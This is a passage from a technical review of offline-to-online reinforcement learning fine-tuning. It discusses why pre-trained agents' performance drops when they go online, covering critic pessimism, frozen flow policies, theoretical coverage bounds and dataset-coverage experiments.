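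Lee and colleagues consider this spread of low values to new states protective. States early in fine-tuning differ only slightly from recorded ones, so the critic's values stay low there and the policy stays near familiar behaviour. The WSRL researchers blame much the same property for the spiral. Two differences between the experiments help explain the disagreement. Lee's group dropped CQL's penalty when fine-tuning began and kept some recorded data in the mix, while the Kitchen agents trained with the penalty but without the recorded data. A pessimistic starting point seems to help if the agent can still train on old data, but it can do harm if the old data is gone and the penalty still applies.

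The amount of pessimism also matters. CQL sets no lower limit on the values it reduces, and *RankQ* (2026) warns that long offline training can push them down far, especially if many of the recorded attempts failed. Cal-QL stops at the estimated value of the recorded behaviour. In the example, a lower limit of 6 would have given A a target of 5.94, enough to keep it ahead of B. However, the limit applies only in recorded states, and Cal-QL's values still fell in Kitchen without the recordings.

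Keeping the penalty throughout fine-tuning can also limit improvement. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned CQL without offline data on four tasks, with and without the penalty, and the agents without it finished at the same level or higher on all four. Lee and colleagues found that agents with the penalty failed to improve in HalfCheetah. They also found that removing it can make the early steps unstable when the dataset is narrow.

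A pessimistic algorithm can still overestimate values. *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) let pre-trained locomotion agents act with some added noise and compared the critic's values with the returns that followed. Relative to an agent trained online with SAC that performed similarly, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated, while EDAC, whose pessimism comes from a large group of critics, underestimated heavily. CQL's overestimation does not contradict its guarantee, which does not extend to new states.

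A single critic can overestimate some values and underestimate others. In runs from early, middle and late checkpoints of a fine-tuned agent, *OGPO* found values scattered widely above and below the actual returns. *OGPO* then changed the policy's updates so that an action counted as better or worse than average only if every critic in a group agreed. This greatly reduced the initial drop. Wrong comparisons between actions therefore seem to contribute to the drop, whether the individual values are too high or too low.

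Zhang and colleagues tried to measure such comparisons directly using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The rankings from CQL, TD3+BC and EDAC matched the true returns much less closely than those from SAC. This fits their finding that the offline agents improved slowly online, but it is only a correlation. Another limitation is that they ranked state-action pairs from nearby moments of the same episode. A policy has to compare different actions in the same state, so a critic could do badly on their test and still give the right action the highest value.

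### Replacing the critic

If the inherited critic is the problem, starting with a new one should help. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pre-train only a policy, by behaviour cloning, then briefly train a new critic on the offline data before the agent goes online. On a hard OGBench task with three cubes, the new critic's values rose quickly during fine-tuning, while those of an inherited critic stayed low. Across the benchmark tasks, agents with new critics did about as well as those with inherited critics, or better.

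The inherited critics in this study had no explicit pessimistic penalty. Li and colleagues suggest that the critics' values were low because failed attempts far outnumber successes in the data and bootstrapping spreads the poor returns. They tested this in a 16-square grid, where they could calculate every value exactly, and the inherited critic's error was larger throughout fine-tuning. But they had deliberately built a mismatch between old and true values into the grid. In the robot tasks, their method also changes how the policy learns before deployment, so the gain may not all come from the critic.

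Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, avoided that problem by starting every agent from the same pre-trained policy. On six robot-arm tasks, a pre-trained critic gave little or no advantage over one with random weights, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Their explanation is that a Q-value assumes the agent will keep following a particular policy, so a critic can be accurate for the old policy and still be a poor guide to a better one. Even when the old policy succeeded almost every time, the relative values its critic gave to actions differed somewhat from those given by the critic of a policy perfected online.

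Their experiment measures how fast agents learn and how well they finish, but not how far their performance falls at the start, so it is only partly relevant to the drop. An inherited critic can sometimes help. In the WSRL experiments, it sped up fine-tuning on AntMaze, where the recorded data cover the maze broadly.

These interventions show that the choice of critic affects fine-tuning, and in the tests by Lee's and Luo's groups it determined whether a good policy survived. They do not show that the critic is the only cause of the drop. When Cho and colleagues penalised changes to the critic, it changed more slowly, but the agents still collapsed. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) describes the reverse sequence, in which the policy collapsed first and the critic then failed for lack of varied data.

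## What goes wrong in the policy itself?

Cho and colleagues penalised changes to the critic, which tests whether rapid change causes the collapse. In each state, they converted the critic's values for different actions into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities, and penalised any shift from the pre-trained probabilities. Slowing the critic in this way did not reliably prevent the collapse on the four tasks they tried.

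The result is evidence against rapid change as the cause, but weaker evidence about the critic's errors. A critic that stays close to its pre-trained version keeps that version's mistakes about unfamiliar states, and these mistakes can mislead the policy as soon as the agent reaches those states.

Cho and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the critic's values. In each state, they compared the current policy's action with the one the pre-trained policy would have taken. They counted a mistake if the current critic rated the new action higher but the critic from the end of fine-tuning rated the old one higher. If such mistakes caused the collapse, they should become more common before it. But in some cases mistakes became more common without any collapse, and in others performance fell without a clear rise in mistakes. Neither the size of the disagreements between the two critics nor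 the amount the values changed at each update predicted the collapse any better.

These measurements come from only three runs per task, and the final critic's estimates may be unreliable because the agents used CQL without offline data, which finished well below its starting level on kitchen-partial. Cho and colleagues conclude only that the critic-side remedies they tried are insufficient, and say that an unstable critic may still contribute.

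Restraining the policy had a much larger effect. In a separate test on kitchen-mixed, all agents followed the same schedule for the critic's pessimism, but some were also penalised for moving their policy away from the pre-trained one. Success fell by 57 points without this penalty and by 3 with it. On the door task, where success again had little room to fall, the penalty made no real difference.

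However, a policy that barely changes can hardly get worse in an unchanged environment, whatever is wrong with the critic. It also keeps the agent near states where the critic is more likely to be accurate. Testing whether the problem can start in the policy requires a policy that the critic does not train.

### Policies that propose several actions

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (October 2026) studies such policies. Many of the agents described so far use a Gaussian policy, which gives one average action for each state and some random variation around it. Suppose half the recordings show a robot steering left around an obstacle (−1) and half show it steering right (+1). A Gaussian fitted to these recordings has an average of 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle.

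A flow policy can learn both routes. It starts with random noise, z, and turns it into an action in a series of small steps. Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, train it by drawing a straight line from z to a recorded action a and picking a random point on it,

x = (1 − t)z + ta

where t lies between 0 and 1. Given the state, x and t, the network learns to output the direction a − z, with the squared error as its loss. After training, some starting values lead to −1 and others to +1, with few ending up in between. This is still behaviour cloning, but it preserves the choice between two actions instead of averaging them.

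Training a flow policy to seek high Q-values directly is slow and often unstable, because the calculation has to run back through every step. The three algorithms in *Freeze, Don't Clone* therefore separate imitation from choice:

- IFQL uses the flow policy to propose 32 or 64 actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value.
- QC does the same with sequences of five actions.
- FQL, the algorithm of Park and colleagues, trains a second policy that produces an action in a single step. This policy seeks high Q-values while staying close to the flow policy's output.

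### How cloning narrows the choice

During offline training, the flow policy imitates the dataset. If cloning continues after the dataset is gone, the policy imitates the agent's own recent actions, which are mostly those the critic rated highest early on. It then proposes those actions more often, so the critic has fewer alternatives to choose from and the next batch of experience is even less varied.

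Suppose 10% of the flow policy's proposals use a grip that would solve the task. Among 32 proposals, the grip appears at least once about 97% of the time. If cloning on recent experience cuts its share to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 3%. Even a perfect critic cannot choose the grip when it is not among the proposals, and an imperfect critic gets little data for learning the grip's value.

The remedy in *Freeze, Don't Clone* is to stop cloning and freeze the flow policy when fine-tuning begins. The critic and FQL's one-step policy keep learning, so the agent can still improve by choosing better among the actions it learned offline.

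The researchers tested this on 35 tasks from seven OGBench domains, with three random seeds per task. They pre-trained each agent for a million updates, then discarded the offline data and fine-tuned the agent for a million steps. The agents that continued cloning and those that stopped began from the same saved networks. Stopping the cloning improved the overall performance of all three algorithms, especially IFQL, and often brought it close to that of agents that kept the offline data.

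On two domains, the researchers also varied when cloning stopped. In cube-double, a robot arm arranges two cubes, and in antsoccer, a four-legged robot dribbles a ball to a target.

| Online step at which cloning stopped | Final success, cube-double | Final success, antsoccer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 800,000 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

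Stopping cloning immediately worked best, but even stopping at step 800,000 was better than never stopping. The researchers suggest this is because cloning damages the network gradually. The layer nearest the output changed substantially within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, while deeper layers changed more slowly and remained partly usable.

The paper does not name the algorithm behind these scores, and its other results for continued cloning are worse. FQL agents that kept cloning finished at 0% on both domains, while those that stopped reached 98% on cube-double and 30% on antsoccer.

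These experiments are mainly about lasting failure. The researchers tested each agent only every 100,000 steps, so they would have missed a fall and recovery as quick as those of the HiP3 agents. The results explain forgetting, as defined earlier, better than they explain unlearning.

### Which fails first?

To track the damage, the researchers tested the networks on recorded states held out from training. With continued cloning, the flow policy's error in reproducing the recorded actions rose sharply within 100,000 steps. Its actions also became less varied, both within a single state and across states. The gap between the critic's values for the best and worst fifths of recorded episodes narrowed, so the critic separated good behaviour from bad less clearly.

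The cloning loss does not train the critic, so *Freeze, Don't Clone* concludes that the damage must reach the critic through the narrow data the agent collects. This is convincing for IFQL, whose critic learns only from actions in its data. In FQL, cloning can also affect the critic through its target, which uses the next action chosen by the one-step policy, because cloning indirectly affects that policy.

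In both cases the policy can start the failure. The agents that stopped cloning kept improving, even though they had the same inherited critic and had lost the same offline data. The critic's errors can still cause harm, and freezing the policy may work partly by limiting that harm. A frozen flow policy proposes actions like those in the recordings, so the critic seldom has to evaluate the unfamiliar actions on which it is least reliable.

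### Testing other explanations

IFQL and FQL both collapsed at every cloning-loss weight tested, from 0.1 to 10 times the default. This suggests that a badly chosen weight didn't cause the collapse, but the evidence is weaker for IFQL. Cloning is the only loss that trains IFQL's flow network, and the optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Multiplying the whole loss by ten therefore hardly changes the updates.

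Adam also carries running averages of past gradients from pre-training into fine-tuning, where they may be out of date. Clearing them when fine-tuning began did not help. All six combinations of algorithm and task that continued cloning still finished at zero.

Another possibility is that the agent started fine-tuning with too little data. The researchers had the pre-trained agent collect 25,000 transitions before training resumed, five times as many as in WSRL's warm-up. This kept IFQL and FQL from falling to near zero on cube-double and antsoccer, even when they continued cloning. But the agents that stopped cloning still did much better, so a broader starting dataset seems to weaken the feedback loop but not eliminate it.

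### Why freezing fails with a Gaussian policy

IFQL's success seems to depend more on its flow policy than on the cautious critic it shares with IQL. The agent still improved without offline data when a standard critic replaced the cautious one, but it made no progress when a Gaussian policy replaced the flow policy.

This is probably because the actions a Gaussian policy proposes are too similar for the critic's choice to make much difference. In the obstacle example, most of the 32 proposals would cluster around 0, and even the best might hit the obstacle. Continued training could move the average to one side, but freezing the policy prevents this.

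The researchers also tested ReBRAC, a refinement of TD3+BC with a Gaussian policy, and it collapsed whether or not cloning continued. This is a less direct test of freezing because ReBRAC has no separate policy to freeze, and turning off its cloning loss leaves the policy free to follow the critic's errors. FQL failed in a similar way when the researchers cut the link between its one-step policy and the frozen flow policy. Success fell to zero on both domains, so a frozen policy is useful only if it still influences what the agent does.

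A Gaussian policy can be fine-tuned without offline data. Cho and colleagues' ANCHOR agents have Gaussian policies and learned well, but the restraint on them is temporary. A flow policy seems to matter most when the freeze is permanent.

### Losing variety while getting better

A loss of variety does not always hurt performance. Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, fine-tuned robot policies on simulated tasks with several possible solutions. One task had 24 routes around obstacles. The pre-trained policy succeeded 94% of the time overall, and at least 80% of the time on 20 of the routes. Fine-tuning with four standard methods raised overall success to between 98% and 100%, but the fine-tuned policies succeeded at least 80% of the time on only one to six routes on average.

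Two of those methods leave the pre-trained network frozen. The one that adds small corrections to the network's actions kept one route, and the one that chooses its input noise kept two. So freezing preserves the actions a network can produce, but the agent may still use very few of them. Longhini and colleagues suspect that the reward favoured shorter routes. When they added a reward for keeping behaviours distinct, the two methods kept about seven and ten routes and still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

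Learning normally narrows a policy to a good solution. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, however, the agents narrowed their choices before the critic had learned which actions were good, and continued cloning then removed the alternatives from the policy.

Even a flow policy may not capture all the variety in its dataset. Dong and colleagues found that actions from one pre-trained policy were much less varied than those pooled from three policies trained on the same data. They used several policies to collect the critic's first online data, which improved fine-tuning by an average of 26% over starting with a pre-trained critic.

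### How far the result reaches

The result is not specific to flow policies, since it also holds for IDQL, which uses a diffusion policy (another kind of network that turns noise into actions). Stopping cloning let IDQL improve on both cube-double and antsoccer. On antsoccer, continued cloning drove performance towards zero even when training still included the offline data, so missing data cannot fully explain the decline there.

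Freezing also worked with human recordings. On two robot-arm tasks, with 300 demonstrations per task from six operators of varying skill, it prevented the collapse and performed as well as keeping the data. With low-quality recordings, a frozen IFQL agent exceeded its offline performance on both datasets tested, which suggests that poor recordings can contain useful actions for the critic to find.

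Cho and colleagues provide some independent support. They penalised IFQL's policy for moving away from a frozen copy of itself and gradually removed the penalty. Final success rose from 25% to 92% in a maze with a humanoid robot and from 8% to 40% on antsoccer. But the early drop on antsoccer was no smaller, and the same change did not improve FQL's final success on either task they tried.

The cloning loop cannot explain every collapse. CQL agents failed on Kitchen without offline data, even though CQL has no cloning loss of this kind. IQL does train its policy by imitation, giving more weight to actions with high estimated values. The loop might therefore explain IQL's collapse on Kitchen, which pessimism could not, but *Freeze, Don't Clone* does not test IQL.

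A critic can also go wrong when the policy is good. In Li and colleagues' grid experiment, the inherited critic did worse than the new one even though the researchers had replaced the agent's policy with a near-optimal one that the critic could not make worse.

All the tests of freezing the policy used the same environment as the recordings. The researchers acknowledge that a large change in the environment may eventually require the frozen policy to adapt. If a robot's leg became much heavier, for example, it might need stronger torques than any in its recordings. IFQL's critic could learn that the old actions no longer worked, but it would still have to choose among actions proposed by a policy trained on the lighter leg.

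## What must a dataset cover, according to theory?

A critic misestimates the value of actions missing from the dataset, and a frozen policy cannot output a torque that nobody recorded. Since at least 2003, theorists have tried to measure such gaps in the data and to work out how many episodes an agent needs to learn a good policy from recordings, from its own experience, or from both.

Many of these results concern tabular problems, which are small enough for the agent to keep a separate estimate for every state and action in a table. Each problem has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The agent must find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

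### Coverage as a ratio

Concentrability is the ratio of how often a target policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the dataset. Single-policy concentrability, C, is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs and time steps when the target is the best policy. A dataset recorded from the best policy has C = 1, the lowest possible value.

Suppose that in a one-step task the best policy visits only three pairs.

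| Pair | Best policy's visits | Share of the dataset | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | infinite |

The other 60% of the dataset consists of pairs that the best policy never visits, which have a ratio of 0 and do not affect C. But pair 3 is missing from the dataset, so C is infinite. The largest ratio among the other pairs is 3.

All-policy concentrability is a much stricter standard because it takes the largest ratio over every policy the agent could follow, including bad ones. An expert's recordings may have C = 1, but their all-policy concentrability is infinite if the expert never takes one of the available actions.

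A dataset that covers a single policy can be enough if the algorithm is pessimistic. *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a machine with several levers. Lever 1 gives an average reward of 1, and every other lever gives an average reward of 1 − 3ε. The dataset contains many pulls of lever 1 and none of the others. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to the untried levers, so it correctly picks lever 1.

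However, the algorithm cannot verify that its choice is correct, since an untried lever might have paid more. To guarantee its choice, it would need on the order of 1/ε² pulls of every other lever. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano call learning with such a guarantee verifiable learning. They show that recorded data alone can be enough for it if the data covers every policy, although clearly bad policies need less coverage than nearly optimal ones.

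C also has limited practical use. An engineer cannot calculate it from the dataset alone, because it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows in advance.

### What recordings and exploration cost

For offline learning, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, proved that an agent needs about

H³SC/ε²

episodes when ε is small, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. No offline algorithm can do better in the worst case once C is at least 2. An agent that learns online from scratch needs about H³SA/ε² episodes. In both cases, halving ε quadruples the number.

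The two formulas differ only in that C replaces A. An agent without data may have to try all A actions in every state, but a dataset with a small C in effect narrows the choice to about C actions. With 20 actions and C = 3, offline learning needs roughly 15% as many episodes as online learning. C can be infinite even if the dataset lacks only a tenth of what the best policy does, and the offline formula then gives no guarantee.

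*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) therefore allows the dataset to miss a fraction σ of the best policy's visits, averaged over the time steps. Its partial concentrability, C(σ), is the lowest value we can give the largest ratio by leaving out pairs that make up at most σ of those visits. In the example, C(0) is infinite. Leaving out pair 3 gives C(0.1) = 3, and leaving out pair 2 as well gives C(0.4) = 2.

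Suppose the agent has N recorded episodes and collects M new ones, with K = N + M. The algorithm of Li and colleagues finds a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N + M ≥ c₁ × [H³S C(σ)/ε²] × log²(K/δ)

M ≥ c₁ × [H³SA min(Hσ, 1)/ε²] × log(K/δ)

for a sufficiently large constant c₁. N and M must also each exceed a minimum that does not depend on ε.

The condition on N + M gives the number of episodes, recorded and new counted equally, needed to learn to act well in the part of the task that the dataset covers. The condition on M gives the number of new episodes needed to explore the part that the dataset misses. It contains A instead of C(σ) because the recorded episodes do not narrow the choice of action there. The best policy may spend an average of at most Hσ steps per episode in the missing part.

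In a task with 10 steps and 20 actions, where σ = 0.01 and C(σ) = 3, the combined method needs 150 episodes in total for every 1,000 that pure online learning needs, and at least 100 of those 150 must be new (again leaving out constants and logarithms). If σ were 0.1, Hσ would be 1, and the agent would need 1,000 new episodes, as many as if it had no recordings. A small gap at each step can therefore remove the whole saving in a long task.

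Whether a state-action pair counts as missing can depend on the size of the dataset. If the best policy visits a pair 10% of the time and the dataset contains it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000. With a small dataset, it is more efficient to treat the pair as missing and explore it. With a huge dataset, 0.01% may be enough. The algorithm finds the best trade-off without being given σ.

To do this, it uses a third of the new episodes to estimate how often different policies reach each pair, another third to run a policy that imitates the dataset, and the rest to run one that explores more widely. It then applies a pessimistic offline algorithm to the old and new data together.

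However, the proof requires a very large sample, with M at least H¹⁸S¹⁴A¹⁴ times a constant and a logarithmic factor. Even for two steps, two states and two actions, H¹⁸S¹⁴A¹⁴ alone is about 70 trillion. The saving is therefore proved only for extremely small ε, where the terms with 1/ε² exceed this minimum. The result shows how each kind of data can supply part of the required information, but engineers cannot use it to estimate how many episodes a robot will need.

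### Does combining the two help?

Xie, Jiang and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave the agent a reference policy instead of a dataset. In each episode, the agent can run the reference policy or any other, and every episode counts towards the total. They proved that in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of H³S × min(C, A)/ε² episodes.

Choosing between two simple strategies achieves this. If C is smaller than A, the agent can run only the reference policy and learn offline from the results. Otherwise, it can ignore the reference policy and explore from scratch. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no mixture of the two has a better worst-case guarantee.

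The proof uses an environment in which the agent faces a separate choice among A actions in each state at each step. The reference policy picks at random among C of these actions, one of which is the best. The agent can therefore rule out the other actions, but it still has to compare the C candidates, however cleverly it explores.

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, by contrast, proved that combining recordings with new episodes can beat using either alone. They treat the recordings as free and count only new episodes. In their example, the agent starts in one state and moves to one of two others, where it chooses among three actions. In one of these states, the actions differ so little that comparing them takes about 1/ε² trials, but the dataset already contains enough trials. In the other, a few trials of each action would be enough to identify the best one, but the dataset includes only one action.

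An agent that uses only the recordings cannot find the best action in the poorly recorded state, and in at least one version of the environment its expected loss is on the order of √ε. To reach the target loss of ε, an agent that ignores the recordings needs about 1/ε² new episodes, and the combined method needs at most about 1/ε^1.6. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the offline agent would lose 0.1, ten times the target. The agent that ignores the recordings would need 10,000 new episodes, and the combined method would need at most about 1,600.

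Xie, Jiang and colleagues count every episode, which makes combining old and new data look less useful. This explains only part of their disagreement with Li and colleagues, who also count old and new episodes together but still find that combining them reduces the total needed. Coverage is the more important difference. When C is finite, a near-optimal policy can be learned from enough reference-policy data, so exploration is never essential. When the data have a gap, offline learning alone may fail however many episodes are recorded, and some targeted exploration can fill the gap. Li and colleagues point out that the lower bound of Xie, Jiang and colleagues describes the worst case under complete coverage, so the two results do not contradict each other.

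*Policy Finetuning* itself contains an example of such a gain. The reference policy there is good only for the first h steps of an episode, with a largest ratio of C over those steps. A method that explores the later steps and learns the earlier ones from the reference policy needs about

[H²hSC + (H − h)³SAC²]/ε²

episodes when ε is small. With 100 steps, 20 actions, h = 90 and C = 2, this is about 9% of the figure for pure online learning. With h = 50 and C = 5, it is more than three times that figure.

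Poor data can therefore make the guarantee for a combined method worse than the guarantee for online learning alone. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano found the same problem in Hy-Q, an algorithm by Song and colleagues (2022) that trains on offline and online data together. Its bound is proportional to the larger of 1 and the square of a coverage coefficient. A coefficient of 10 therefore makes the bound 100 times as large as a coefficient of 1 does, and better data cannot reduce the bound further once the coefficient has fallen to 1.

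These comparisons are between upper bounds, which limit how badly an algorithm can do, so they do not show that Hy-Q actually learns more slowly with poor data. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's method has a guarantee that is never much worse than the online one, whatever the recordings contain. But unlike Hy-Q, it has to list an exponentially large set of policies, so it can run only on the smallest problems.

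### Good data for the result, or for the time spent learning

According to *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Tan and Xu (2024) extended the idea of partial coverage to larger problems, where agents generalise between states. Huang and colleagues propose a simpler analysis that does not divide the task into covered and uncovered parts.

Their method adds the recordings to the data of an ordinary optimistic online algorithm, which tries the policy with the highest plausible value. At the end, it switches to pessimism and returns the policy with the highest cautious estimate. The final policy's expected shortfall is then proportional to

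1/√(N/C′ + M)

where C′ is their own version of concentrability. It compares how hard it is to estimate the best policy's value from the recordings with how hard it is for the policy that made them. If C′ = 4, then 10,000 recorded episodes are worth 2,500 new ones. If the data are so poor that C′ is as large as N, they are worth about one episode, and the agent learns at the usual online rate. In this analysis, poor data are useless but harmless.

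Huang and colleagues also study regret, which is the total reward an agent loses during online learning compared with always following the best policy. How much the recordings help reduce regret depends on how well they cover policies that are clearly worse than the best, because the agent then doesn't have to try those policies itself. With the best possible coverage of these policies, 3,000 recorded episodes can halve the bound on regret over 1,000 new ones.

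Recordings of only the best policy give no such saving. The data does not identify this policy as the best, so the agent still has to try the alternatives. Huang and colleagues tested this in a small random environment with five states, ten actions and three steps, averaging over 100 trials. With 1,000 recorded episodes from the best policy, the agent found better final policies than with data from worse policies, but its regret was slightly higher than with no recordings. Because it favoured actions that were rare in the data, it took bad actions more often than the purely online agent.

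They recommend recordings of good behaviour when only the final policy matters, and recordings of varied, suboptimal behaviour when mistakes during learning also matter. They also construct an environment in which no combined method can do better, which shows that both rates are the best possible in the worst case, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

### Some environments are hard to cover

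A poor ratio can be due to the environment rather than to how the data was collected. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the lowest all-policy concentrability that any dataset could achieve, even one designed with perfect knowledge of the environment. Coverability is therefore a property of the environment, and no real dataset's all-policy concentrability can be lower.

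For each state-action pair, there is a highest probability with which any policy can reach it at a given step. "The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning" proves that coverability equals the sum of these probabilities over all pairs, at the step where that sum is largest.

Suppose a robot enters one of 1,000 rooms and then chooses between two actions. If the room is picked uniformly at random, no policy can reach a particular pair of room and action with a probability above 1/1,000. Adding up these maximum probabilities over all 2,000 pairs gives a coverability of 2. If the robot chooses the room, it can reach any pair with certainty, and the coverability is 2,000. Different policies can then go to different rooms, so even a perfectly designed dataset could devote only a small share of its data to each pair if it had to cover them all.

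Low coverability also makes online learning easier. Xie, Foster and colleagues proved that for GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm, regret over T episodes grows roughly as H√(CT), where C is the coverability. The agent doesn't need the ideal dataset. If such a dataset could exist, different policies must lead to overlapping situations, which limits how often the agent can encounter something very new.

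This result does not depend directly on the number of states, so it can apply to agents that learn from images. If a game has 50 underlying situations but millions of possible screens, coverability depends on the 50 situations and the number of actions. Adding a changing background that the agent cannot influence does not raise coverability.

A single-policy version of coverability could not distinguish an easy environment from one in which finding the best policy takes extremely long, because data recorded from the best policy has C = 1 in every environment.

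### When good coverage is not enough

An agent with a camera has so many possible states that a bound proportional to their number, S, is of little use. Such an agent needs a neural network that generalises from the states it has seen. Ideally, the amount of data needed would then depend on coverage and on how many different value functions the network can represent, but not on S.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, proved that even with good coverage and a suitable network, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy can grow with the number of states. They constructed a family of environments with two actions and an all-policy concentrability of at most 16. The agent has only two candidate value functions to consider, and these include the true value function of every policy. Even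 so, any offline algorithm with fewer samples than a constant times the cube root of the number of states will lose a fixed fraction of the highest possible return in at least one of these environments. With 10³⁰ states, avoiding this loss would take at least a constant times 10¹⁰ samples.

The difficulty comes from over-coverage, which means that the dataset includes states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. When there are many states, the agent cannot work out from a limited sample where its actions lead. An online agent would never encounter the unreachable states.

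This dataset may seem artificial, since recordings normally come from policies that someone ran, so Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a second result for data collected that way. The number of samples needed still grows either as a power of S or exponentially with the concentrability or the length of the task. Here the agent can reach the misleading states, but only at some time steps, and the dataset contains them far more often than the agent would normally encounter them.

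Standard guarantees avoid this problem by assuming completeness, which means that the network can represent the true value function and every temporal-difference target calculated from any function it can represent. Each target uses the best next action and averages over possible next states. With completeness and good all-policy coverage, the amount of data that established offline algorithms need does not depend directly on S. The GOLF result also assumes completeness.

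Adding one function to the set that a network can represent can break completeness, because the new function produces a new target that the network may be unable to represent. A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the true value function, but it is not necessarily more likely to satisfy completeness.

These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee that an offline agent will learn efficiently whenever its data cover everything and its network can represent the right answer. They do not show that walking robots or mazes are as hard as the constructed environments.

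### The path of performance

None of these bounds describes how performance changes during fine-tuning. Sample-complexity results concern the final policy, and regret is a total over all episodes. Suppose the best policy always succeeds at a task and each success is worth 1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time throughout 1,000 episodes has a regret of 100. So does an agent that starts perfectly, fails 100 times in a row and then recovers fully, although only this second agent has an initial drop.

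The theoretical methods also avoid some of the conditions under which agents collapsed in experiments. The combined methods of Li, of Wagenmaker and Pacchiano, and of Huang all keep using the recordings, so their guarantees do not apply to the Kitchen agents that lost access to their recordings. These methods also calculate their estimates from all the data they use, whereas a neural network changes a little with each batch and can lose its fit to older data. They also assume that the environment has not changed since the recordings were made.

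An optimistic method could cause an initial drop even if its critic is sound. After training on expert recordings, the agent of Huang and colleagues favours actions that the expert avoided, because their value is the most uncertain. Its first episodes may go worse than the expert's simply because it is exploring. A regret bound counts that loss in the same way as a loss caused by forgetting in the critic.

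## How does coverage affect the agent before fine-tuning?

Nobody can calculate concentrability for a real dataset, so researchers look at simpler properties: size (how many transitions the dataset holds), quality (how high its returns are), and coverage (how many different states and actions it contains). Larger datasets often have more coverage, but each property can change without the others.

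D4RL's recordings of Hopper, the one-legged hopping robot, illustrate this. The "medium" dataset comes from a single half-trained policy. The "medium-replay" dataset records the agent's behaviour while it learned that policy, including its early failures. Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, trained seven algorithms on these and other datasets. The scores below use D4RL's normalised scale.

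| Hopper dataset | Transitions | Average score in the data | Score after cloning | Score after CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium | 1,000,000 | 44 | 56 | 71 |
| Medium-replay | 402,000 | 15 | 14 | 89 |

CQL learned a better policy from the medium-replay data than from the medium data, even though the medium-replay data have less than half as many transitions and about a third of the quality. Four of the other six algorithms did too, but behaviour cloning copied the data's poor average behaviour. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, however, CQL did better with the medium data, so the greater variety of the medium-replay data does not always make up for their lower quality.

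The random dataset also contains varied actions, but CQL learned almost nothing from it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) explains that a random policy covers the actions well, but only in the states it can reach. A hopper that acts at random soon falls over, so the dataset contains many different falls but very little hopping.

### Counting what a dataset contains

Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure of quality and a measure of coverage that researchers can calculate. Trajectory quality (TQ) is

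(average return in the dataset − return of a random policy) / (return of an expert − return of a random policy)

State-action coverage (SACo) is

different state-action pairs in the dataset / different state-action pairs in a reference dataset

The reference dataset is the same size and comes from the same environment. Schweighofer and colleagues used the full record of an online agent's training, which they expected to be the most varied.

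If a random policy's average return is 10 and an expert's is 110, a dataset with an average return of 60 has a TQ of 0.5. If the dataset contains 20,000 different pairs and the reference dataset contains 50,000, its SACo is 0.4. Both measures are crude, because a few excellent episodes hardly raise TQ if the rest are poor, and SACo counts a useless pair the same as one the best policy needs.

Schweighofer and colleagues recorded five kinds of data in six small environments: random behaviour, expert behaviour, a mixture of the two, an expert that took 20% of its actions at random, and an agent's whole training history. They repeated this five times, which gave 150 datasets. They then trained each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset, for 6,750 runs.

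The results depended on the type of algorithm. Deep Q-networks (DQN) and its variants needed high SACo to do well. DQN is an online method that estimates a value for every available action and picks the action with the highest value. Behaviour cloning needed high TQ. CQL and two other restrained algorithms did well if either measure was high or both were moderate.

The scores are somewhat too favourable to offline learning, because Schweighofer and colleagues used the best policy from any point in training, which they found by testing policies in the environment. Someone with only the recordings couldn't do that. The results are also correlations, and an expert dataset differs from a random one in more than its coverage.

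### Adding the missing pairs

Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021) varied coverage directly in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*. They recorded a policy that usually took the best action and otherwise took a random one, in six environments that included simple grids and a pole-balancing task. When random actions were rare, the recorded behaviour was nearly perfect, but DQN struggled to learn from it. DQN did better with more random actions, although in some environments too many made the data too poor.

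The researchers then included every state-action pair in the data at least once. DQN improved substantially in all six environments, but CQL gained very little because it had already learned well from narrow, near-optimal data.

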